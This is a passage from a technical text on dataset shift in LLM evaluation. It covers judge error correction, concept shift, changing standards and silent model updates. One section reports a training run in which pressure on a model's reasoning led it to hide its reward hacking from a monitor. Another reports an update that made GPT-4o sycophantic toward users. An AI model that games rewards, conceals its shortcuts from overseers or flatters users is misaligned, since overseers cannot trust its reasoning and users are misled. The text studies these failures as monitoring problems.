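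*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* argues that a team can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model it tests only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. The judge in the earlier example, which grades long responses less accurately than short ones, doesn't meet this condition.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied the rates from this small sample to 65,704 pairs, and acknowledged as a limitation that this assumes the rates stay constant across all of them.

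The false-positive rate of 3.2 percent is based on three mistakes, and its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 1 to 9 percent. If GPT-5.4 called 5 percent of pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 2 percent, but it could plausibly be anything from zero to about 4.6 percent. The researchers account for the small sample by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates, but this does not correct for any systematic difference between the 164 pairs and the rest.

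The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) was much worse. It checked the work of agents that handle transactions over several turns of conversation, and it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. The paper calculates that if a judge like this reports defects in 10 percent of cases, the true rate is 29 to 56 percent. Catch rates of 18 to 22 percent and false-flag rates of 0 to 5 percent reproduce that range. The paper calls the calculation illustrative, partly because it measured the catch rate over patterns of defect, while the formula needs the rate over individual turns.

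In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true defect rate. That conclusion is too strong if the judge really catches 20 percent of defects. In that case, no flags in 1,000 independent cases would put the true rate below about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The absence of flags is uninformative only if the judge might catch none of the defects in these particular cases, which would mean that its measured catch rate did not apply to them.

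### When the judge's error rates change

All of these corrections fail if P(x|y) changes in a way that affects the judge's error rates. Suppose more people start asking for help with crime novels, and the harm judge's false-flag rate rises from 5 to 10 percent while the true rate of harm stays at 10 percent. The judge now flags 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent of the traffic, and the old formula gives (0.18 − 0.05)/0.85, or 15.3 percent. The team would report that harm had risen by more than half when it hadn't changed.

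The error can also go the other way. If people with harmful aims learn to phrase their requests so that the judge catches only 45 percent of them, the flag rate falls to 9 percent and the formula gives 4.7 percent, so harm would appear to have halved.

The catch rate can change even if nobody changes how they write. Suppose the judge catches 95 percent of fraud requests and 50 percent of malware requests, and fraud makes up eight ninths of the harmful traffic. The overall catch rate is then 90 percent. If malware grows to half of the harmful traffic, the catch rate falls to 72.5 percent. Treating fraud and malware as separate classes would solve this problem if the judge can tell them apart.

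If the analyst can only put limits on the error rates, the estimate of the true rate is a range. When the judge flags 18 percent of the traffic and the false-flag rate is between 5 and 10 percent, the true rate of harm is between 10 and 15.3 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method for imperfect judges, and notes that the Rogan–Gladen estimator assumes a judge that is better than random guessing.

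Google documented a case in which the link between reward hacking and its visible sign changed. Reward hacking is when a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put optimisation pressure on it.

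During training, the model openly discussed shortcuts less often, with hacking-related terms in its reasoning falling by 61 percent. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

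Here, y is whether the model took a shortcut and x is its written reasoning. P(x|y) changed because the model became less likely to mention the shortcuts it took. A monitor that detected every mention would have caught 88.8 percent of shortcuts at the start and 63.6 percent at the end.

Suppose that 10 percent of solutions were hacks at the start and that hacks rose by 26 percent, as the associated features did, to 12.6 percent. The monitor would flag 8.9 percent of solutions at the start and 8.0 percent at the end. Correcting the second figure with the old catch rate gives an estimate of 9.0 percent, so hacking would seem to have fallen by a tenth when it had risen by about a quarter. Counting hacking-related terms would be even more misleading, since these fell by 61 percent. The number of terms can fall faster than the number of hacks mentioned, for example if the model discusses each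 hack more briefly.

A small number of fresh labels can reveal such a change. In the crime-novel example, the formula's estimate of 15.3 percent implies that about 76 percent of flags are correct, but reviewers who checked 100 flagged conversations would find only about 50 correct flags. Checking flags does not show which harmful conversations the judge misses, so reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged conversations. When people learn to evade the judge, about 6 in every 100 unflagged conversations are harmful, while the old error rates predict about 1 in 200.

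## Concept shift: when the right answer changes

Fresh labels can show that a judge has become less accurate if the reviewers still apply the right standard. Under concept shift, usually a change in P(y|x), a label that was right when someone assigned it can be wrong for the same input a month later.

### What the input leaves out

Widmer and Kubat traced such changes to a hidden context that the input leaves out. One of their examples is the fashionable haircut, which meant one thing to Beatles fans and another to the Depeche Mode generation. If z is the context, then

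P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(z|x), summed over all contexts z

The rule P(y|x,z) can stay the same while P(y|x) changes, because a different context now lies behind the same input.

Suppose an online shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase, and on 1 September shortens this to 14 days for all purchases. A customer asks the shop's chatbot, "I bought these shoes 20 days ago. Can I return them?" The right answer is yes in August and no in September. The questions and the chatbot's replies look the same in both months, so the logs alone would not show the change.

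Only some of the answers change. Say 60 percent of these questions concern purchases up to 14 days old, 25 percent concern purchases 15 to 30 days old, and 15 percent concern older ones. A chatbot that keeps applying the old rule falls from 100 to 75 percent accuracy, and all its mistakes are in the middle group.

The hidden context is the policy in force, and the shop can add it to the prompt:

| The prompt contains | Does the right answer to the same prompt change? | What the model needs |
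|---|---|---|
| The question | Yes, for purchases 15 to 30 days old | No fixed answer is right in both months |
| The question and today's date | No | Knowledge of the new policy and its starting date |
| The question and the current policy | No | The ability to apply a policy it has just read |

In the last two rows, the concept shift has become a covariate shift. September's prompts contain a later date or the words "14 days", but the right answer to each complete prompt is the same as it would have been in August. The task is much easier when the prompt states the policy than when it states the date, because a model's training data probably include many return policies but may not include this shop's new one.

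It's easy to pick the wrong context for the prompt. If the shop honours the terms that applied at the time of sale, a customer who asks on 14 September about shoes bought 20 days ago can return them, because the purchase was on 25 August, but a customer who asks the same thing on 25 September can't. The prompt therefore needs both the old and current policies, the date of the change and today's date.

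### Can more context remove every concept shift?

In theory, a single rule can cover all periods if it takes the date as part of its input, as in the tenancy example.

But the training data contain nothing from next month, so the model still has to get next month's answers elsewhere. Adding context helps in practice when someone can observe the context when the question is asked, and the model knows what follows from it, either from training or from the prompt. A published return policy meets both conditions, while an election result that nobody has reported yet meets neither. A concept that depends on a coin toss also meets neither, because nobody sees the coin before answering.

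Concept shift in language models comes from changes in facts after training, in rules, and in standards for what makes a good answer. These changes differ mainly in how easily an operator can write down the context the model is missing.

### Facts that change after training

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) examined how the passage of time affects language models. Recent experiments distinguish models that never learned a new fact from models that learned it but still give the old answer, two failures that look identical to a user.

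*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed, scoring each model against both the old and the new answers. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher on the new answers than on the old, the largest such margin of the models tested. Using both scores helps distinguish outdated knowledge from a lack of medical knowledge, since either could cause a low score on the new answers.

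Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested for the second failure in *ViAdminShift*. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units, or wards, with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province old wards belong to. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 models met this threshold.

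When the question contained no hint of the date, 14 of those 20 models named only the new province in at most 11 percent of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and a post-reform month raised this to 100 percent for six of the 20. Most of the others also improved greatly, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still named only the old province in 54 percent of answers, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 62 percent.

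The position of the date also mattered. The next table gives the share of answers that named only the old province, in a test on 80 wards:

| Where the date appears | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt ("today is") | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 29–78% for four models; two others mostly gave the new province as well |
| Start of the question ("as of") | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

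Part of this difference may come from the wording, but the same "today is" sentence also worked better in the question than in the system prompt for six of eight models. Being able to look up the date was not enough either. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool for this, with reasoning off and no instruction to use it. Five never called it, and the sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29 percent of questions but still gave the old province every time.

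A model could reasonably read a question about an abolished ward as a question about the old map. Phan and Nguyen checked for this by using ward names that are valid after the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the old province alone in at most 1 percent of cases, so they had probably read the earlier questions that way. DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82 percent of the names that had also existed before the reform.

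Adding the date to a prompt can also introduce errors. It led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to assign wards in unchanged provinces to neighbouring provinces, which lowered their accuracy on those wards by 18 to 21 points. A team that adds the date should therefore also test questions whose answers have not changed.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found a much weaker preference for old facts. It tested four open-weight models on changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024. The models preferred the earlier holder in 4 to 10 percent of the cases where they could produce the later one. Text about the new holders had more time to accumulate in the training data. For the Vietnamese reform, there is probably still far more text about the old map than the new one. If so, the problem is worst just after a change, when users are most likely to ask about it.

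Retrieval helps models that have not learned the new fact. Seven small models answered 71 to 98 percent of questions correctly when Phan and Nguyen gave them a passage written after the reform. When the prompt contained both old and new passages, 14 to 30 percent of the answers were outdated, and adding a date to each passage improved results by at most 4 points. The five models in this test that had learned about the reform gave outdated answers 0 to 5 percent of the time, though they also differed from the small models in size or provider.

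Looking everything up is slow, so it would help to know which answers are likely to be out of date. A model's confidence is a poor guide, because a model can be highly confident in a fact that has since changed. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,511 questions by whether the answer had changed after each model's training cutoff, and trained a linear classifier to predict this from the models' internal activations. They found a signal that was separate from the models' confidence. Since the models had no information about later events, the signal presumably reflects how often that kind of fact changes. A system could use it to decide when to search for a newer answer.

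### Rules and policies

A rule change usually comes with a written text and a start date, so the operator can prepare for it. The danger is that the old text stays in the document collection.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had been reversed. They first found the questions that a model answered correctly without any documents, then added one outdated document and counted how many answers became wrong. On medical questions, 30 percent of these answers became wrong for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 37 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. The lower figures are a better guide to the harm done by old documents alone, because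 the higher ones also reflect the models following instructions, but many companies instruct their chatbots to rely on retrieved documents.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models could detect that a document no longer applied. For each of 50 reversals, they showed models the old document with the question dated once while the guidance was valid and once after it had been replaced. A perfect model would always give the old answer for the first date and never for the second, a gap of 100 percentage points.

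| Model | Dates only | Plus a sentence saying when the guidance ended | Plus a table saying the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |

The dates alone made little difference. This is partly reasonable, because a document's date doesn't show when its advice expired, and a policy from March may still apply in October. When the prompt included the end date, the two large models were almost always right. These are open models from 2024 choosing between two given answers, so the exact figures may not apply to newer systems.

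The shop should therefore label its old policy "applies to purchases before 1 September" if it still honours those terms, and remove the document if it doesn't. Ranking newer documents higher is a weaker remedy. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, a ranking that took dates into account reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but incorrect dates could cause the outdated document to rank higher.

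### Standards of a good answer

Standards are harder to write down, because people often discover them while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model's task was to extract entity names from 100 tweets. The practitioners chose criteria, marked outputs good or bad, and saw how well the automatic checks agreed with their marks.

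Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for the way participants changed their grading criteria as they saw more outputs. Participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The same output could then get a different grade, although neither the input tweet nor the model had changed.

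Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The sessions were too short to test this. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that graders are fitting their criteria to the quirks of a particular sample. If so, the criteria would change again with the next sample, and a team should settle them using a varied set of outputs before comparing scores.

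Standards can also shift across a whole population. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' responses and can reject both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that voters judged unchanged models more harshly month after month for over a year. Returning voters became stricter, and newcomers were stricter from their first vote. Measured changes in the prompts, the interface and how the models were served did not explain the trend. Models on the platform improved greatly over the period, but the share of "both are bad" votes ended close to where it began, so a company tracking only that share would have missed the improvement.

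Some apparent changes in preference are noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often on the harder choices.

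This figure alone doesn't show concept shift, because someone who picks patient A with probability 0.9 every time will sometimes give a different answer even though P(y|x) never changes. Better evidence comes from models that Keswani and colleagues fitted to each session separately. Models for the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12). For the least consistent participants, a model trained on one session also made more errors as time passed, in three of four comparisons. So there was some real change, but it was small over two weeks.

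Developers often train a reward model on such choices to predict which response people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers retrained its reward models on each new batch of human preferences. On later batches that the reward models had not yet trained on, they predicted the preferred response about 55 to 60 percent of the time for fixed conversations and 50 to 55 percent for interactive ones. Guessing would give 50 percent for both. Accuracy on a batch rose once the models had trained on it. This is consistent with changing preferences, but the prompts and the chatbot also changed between batches, so some of the drop in accuracy on new batches may be due to covariate shift.

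An operator can try to put the standard into the input, as the shop did with its policy. An LLM judge already works this way if its prompt contains the grading rules. An experiment in *Who Drifted* (2026) made a judge harsher by telling it, among other things, to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when unsure. Anyone with both versions of the prompt can see what changed.

When nobody can state the standard, it can sometimes be inferred from recent examples of people's choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers current preferences from examples in its prompt. Choices alone don't always identify the preferences, so the method also uses how long people took to decide. But models don't always use such information well. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on users whose preferences changed over a long history, and all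 of them did worse on the changed preferences than on the stable ones. The average gap was only 2.7 points, and a larger problem was that the models were often wrong about stable preferences too.

### A change in the data or in the goal?

Graders may become stricter because the facts have changed or because the team wants something different. In the formula for risk, the sum of L(y, f(x)) P(x,y), new facts change P(x,y), while a new goal changes the loss L. In the grading view, though, the grade is itself the label, so a new goal also appears as a change in P(y|x).

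One way to distinguish concept shift from a change in the graders' standards is to check whether the old grades still look right for the time they were given. "Yes, you can return them" was a correct answer in August, and the September policy does not change that. By contrast, some of Shankar and colleagues' participants went back and changed grades they had already given, because they had revised their idea of a good output and the new idea applied to the earlier outputs too.

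This affects how a team should compare scores over time. Suppose graders accept 80 percent of a model's responses in June and 78 percent of its successor's in December. If the December graders re-grade the June responses and accept only 65 percent, the new model is 13 points better by the current standard, despite its lower original score. Re-grading is right here because the standard changed, but a team should still judge August's answers about returns by August's policy.

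The right response to a shift also depends on whose goal counts. If a company has decided to give users what they like, then users' rising expectations change what counts as correct, and the company should follow them. If it wants accurate medical advice, a growing taste for reassuring answers is no reason to change the standard. Keswani and colleagues raise the same problem for individuals. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they were tired. An AI system should probably follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices alone don't show which it was.

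A grade can also change because the grader learns more. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that feedback collected during a conversation may differ from what people would say after experiencing the consequences. A customer may approve of "Yes, you can return them" and change their mind when the shop refuses the return. The customer's standard and the shop's policy stayed the same, but the customer gave the first grade before knowing the outcome.

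### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

When the return policy changes overnight, old labels for the affected questions become wrong, and mixing them with new ones hides the problem. If the team grades 100 conversations a day and reports the average over the last 1,000, only 300 of those grades reflect the new policy three days after the change. The chatbot's error rate is 25 percent, but the reported average is 7.5 percent. When the date of a change is known, the operator should start a new average on that day, replace the affected test answers and check the document collection. The team can keep labels for purchases up to 14 days old or over 30 days old, because they are still correct.

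When nobody announces the change, the operator has to infer it. Widmer and Kubat's program FLORA2 used two signs of drift: a fall in accuracy and a sudden increase in the complexity of its concept description. When either appeared, it cut its window of recent examples by 20 percent. A chatbot's operator rarely learns the correct answer after each reply, so they would need a steady supply of newly graded conversations to detect drift this way.

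Gradual change, such as the rising standards on Chatbot Arena, is easy to miss because each month looks much like the last. If acceptance falls by one point a month, it will have fallen 12 points after a year. Current graders can reveal the trend by re-grading a fixed set of old responses.

For training, the difficulty is how much old data to keep. A short window contains too few examples to learn from, and a long one contains too many outdated ones. Widmer and Kubat cite a result by the theorists Helmbold and Long, whose algorithm can keep its error below ε if the concept changes between examples by no more than an amount proportional to

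ε² / (d ln(1/ε))

where d measures the complexity of the concepts. Halving the permitted error from 10 to 5 percent means that the concept must change about five times more slowly. An alternative to a fixed window is to give each example less weight as it ages. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work showing that this limits the losses from drifting preferences, while a standard method of preference training that treats all examples equally gets worse.

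When a change recurs, the old material is worth keeping. Suppose the shop extends its return period every December. If the team deletes the holiday policy and its test questions each January, it has to rebuild them eleven months later, and a model trained only on recent data will have lost the holiday answers. Widmer and Kubat stored old concept descriptions for this reason. In *Tracking Context Changes Through Meta-Learning*, Widmer (1997) went further, with programs that learned to detect the current context during ordinary use, and reported substantial gains in accuracy. The shop's task is easier because it knows when December begins. It can keep both policies on file, each with the dates when it applies, and add the right one to the prompt.

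## When the model changes and the world does not

The shop's chatbot can start answering questions about returns badly even if the returns policy and the customers' questions haven't changed. Many companies rent their chatbot's language model from a provider, which runs it on its own servers and can change it at any time.

The classical definitions have no place for such an event. In the formula for risk, the sum of L(y, f(x)) P(x,y), all three kinds of dataset shift change P(x,y), while f, the model, stays fixed. A model change is a change in f. Because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, it helps to write q(r|x) for the probability that the deployed system gives reply r to prompt x. The share of all replies that are r is then

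P(r) = Σ q(r|x) P(x), summed over all prompts x

A model change alters q. The replies in the logs change, although neither P(x) nor P(y|x), the right answer to each prompt, has changed.

### What can change behind one name

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes providers make after release by layer. At the model layer, a provider may train the weights further or quantize them, storing each number with fewer bits so the model is cheaper to run. At the system layer, it may edit the system prompt, a safety classifier, the retrieval system or the rules that route requests to servers. At the surface layer, a chatbot may behave differently from the programming interface (API) to the same model.

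Whether a new system prompt counts as a model change depends on what x includes. A company that writes its own system prompt can treat it as part of x, in which case editing it is covariate shift. For someone who can't see the system prompt, x is only the message they send, and q covers everything between that message and the reply, so editing the prompt changes q.

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it through several versions of the model. Version names give customers partial protection against such changes. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on what they disclose. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them is the one described in the provider's safety report.

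Evidence is mixed on whether a model served under a fixed name stays the same. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) repeated 164 coding tasks on a dated version of GPT-5.4 after about three months. The average score fell from 0.93 to 0.92, and the outcome differed on only four tasks. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), however, reports a change under a Claude model name that Anthropic documents as fixed. One component of the bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

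### Why "drift" is a poor name for it

Researchers often call a model change "drift". *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, lists the prompts, the model, the retrieval system and the tools as places drift may occur. The term is adequate for warning that something has changed, but the causes need different repairs.

Suppose the shop's chatbot falls from 90 to 75 percent accuracy. There are at least three possible causes:

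| Cause | Are the old reference answers still right? | Do the old grades still describe the chatbot? | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ask new kinds of question (covariate shift) | Yes | Yes, on the old kinds of question | Examples of the new questions |
| The return policy changes (concept shift) | Not for the affected questions | Not for the affected questions | The new policy in the prompt, and new reference answers |
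| The provider updates the model (model change) | Yes | No | The previous version, or a revised prompt |

A team that mistakes a model change for concept shift may discard reference answers that are still valid. If it mistakes the change for covariate shift, it may reweight its old grades to match current traffic. Those grades are for the old model's answers, so reweighting the prompts can't turn them into grades for the new model.

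### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of model change, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated snapshots, so the study measured how much an acknowledged update can change a model's behavior, though it is easy to misread as having uncovered a hidden update.

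The paper's October 2023 version covers eight tasks: two kinds of mathematics problem, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, questions that require combining several facts, code, a medical exam and visual puzzles. Some results improved and others got worse. GPT-4's accuracy at counting "happy numbers", whole numbers defined by a rule about their digits, fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent, and its score on the medical exam fell from 86.6 to 82.1 percent. Its score on the questions that combine facts rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent.

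Most of the attention went to a test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. In the paper's first version, its accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. In the October version, it fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent between the same two months.

The difference comes from the test set. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the first version were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". On a test of only primes, a switch in the default answer looks like a total loss of ability. Chen and colleagues' later version has 500 primes and 500 composites.

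In the terms used for prior probability shift, the early test had an unrepresentative mix of classes. The October results show that GPT-4 was right about 97.6 percent of primes and 70.4 percent of composites in March, and about 2.4 and 99.8 percent in June. Those rates give its accuracy on any mix:

| Share of primes in the test | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (first version of the paper) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
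| 50% (October version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 11% (all whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000) | 73% | 89% |
| 0% | 70.4% | 99.8% |

The update would have looked like a clear improvement on numbers picked at random from the study's range. But a program that always answered "composite" would also score 89 percent on them. Reporting accuracy separately for each class avoids both mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor went too far in calling all the models "equally awful". To rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit, they left out composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 95 percent of the composites in the range. Their test therefore changed P(x|y) as well as the class mix. On ordinary composites, the March version was right 70 percent of the time while still recognising nearly all the primes, so it could distinguish primes from composites to some extent. The June version, given the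 same prompt, hardly did so.

The model may still have had the ability in June. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mostly in pretraining, from its behaviour, which cheap and frequent fine-tuning can alter. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but in June it skipped the steps and gave only its answer, so its replies averaged about four characters, down from 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6 percent, so most of its advantage came from the written steps. A different prompt might have brought them back in June. But for a company whose product relied on the old prompt, the practical effect was the same as losing the ability.

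### What the companies' own checks missed

Providers test their models before and after each change, and two of them have published accounts of how those tests failed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

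OpenAI's written standard for the model already discouraged sycophancy, so the right answers had not changed. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because users had reacted well. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded and which a flattering model can earn.

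Anthropic's trouble came from the way it served its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's replies in August and early September:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply.
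- A compiler bug sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token. Engineers had exposed it by removing an old workaround while fixing a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

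Noise can hide such a fault. The routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, but after a routine change to load balancing, it affected 16 percent in the worst hour. If misrouted requests fail half the time and all others fail 10 percent of the time, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests raises the overall failure rate from 10 to 10.3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, a team would need to grade about 140,000 replies from before the error began and as many from after. At 16 percent, the overall failure rate reaches 16.4 percent, and about 435 replies from each period would be enough.

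A comparable case followed in spring 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to changes in the product around the model:

| Change | In effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Replies came faster, but users found them less intelligent |
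| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so Claude forgot why it had acted |
| System prompt limits on reply length | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic had tested the new length limits internally for weeks and found no loss. When it later removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3 percent drop. Code reviews and automated tests missed the deletion bug, in part because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The API was never affected, so customers who tested Claude through it would have found nothing wrong.

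### Holding the prompts fixed

An outsider can distinguish a model change from a change in traffic by sending the same prompts repeatedly. If P(x) is constant, the formula for P(r) implies that a change in the replies must come from q. The test does not require knowing the right answers, because it compares old replies with new ones.

The entire prompt has to be identical in every test run. Including today's date or freshly retrieved documents changes P(x). If an LLM judge scores the replies, it must stay the same too, or a change in the judge will look like a change in the model.

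A simple measure is the share of fixed prompts on which two versions of a system behave differently. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, defines it as

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

where g(x) is the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. The paper notes that a difference may be an improvement, and that D misses a change in what an answer contains if the type of outcome stays the same. Randomness is a further complication. If an unchanged model refuses a certain prompt 30 percent of the time, two runs of it disagree with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent. D therefore needs a baseline, which a team can get by comparing the old version with itself.

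Repeated sampling accounts for the randomness in a model's replies. Suppose a model answers yes to a test prompt in 9 of 10 runs in March and 3 of 10 in June. A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both sets of replies come from the same distribution. If they do, the month labels are arbitrary, so the tester can shuffle them repeatedly and count how often a gap at least this large appears. This permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.02.

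The tester raises an alarm when the p-value is below a chosen level. This level is also the false alarm rate of a single check. At a level of 5 percent, hourly checks of a model that never changes would produce about 438 false alarms a year. A lower level reduces false alarms but makes real changes slower to detect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* relates this trade-off to classical change-point detection, in which an analyst monitors a stream of data and tries to detect a change quickly with few false alarms.

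### Tests for a change behind an interface

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the two-sample test to whole replies. Two long replies are almost never identical, so they needed a measure of partial similarity. They took k to be the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, and computed

MMD = E[k(old, old′)] + E[k(new, new′)] − 2 E[k(old, new)]

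where E is an average over pairs of replies. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If two old replies match at 20 positions on average, two new ones at 24, and an old and a new one at 18, the result is 20 + 24 − 36 = 8. If nothing has changed, all three averages are the same and the result is zero, apart from sampling noise.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power (the share of trials in which it detected the change) of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked models, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for four of Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

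At a dollar per audit, checking many endpoints every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by sending only the letter "x" and requesting one token, along with the model's log probabilities for the most likely tokens. These log probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because other users' requests and differences in hardware affect the arithmetic, so the method uses a permutation test to compare their averages.

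The study compared three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of small open models. The AUC is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Prompts in each check | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
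| Model equality testing | 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Some of the alterations were as small as a single step of fine-tuning, which helps explain why model equality testing did worse here than in its own trials. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 commercial endpoints, log probability tracking found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four were in open-weight models, and none were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, so the share of false alarms is unknown. The method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, and only 23 percent of those that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, do so.

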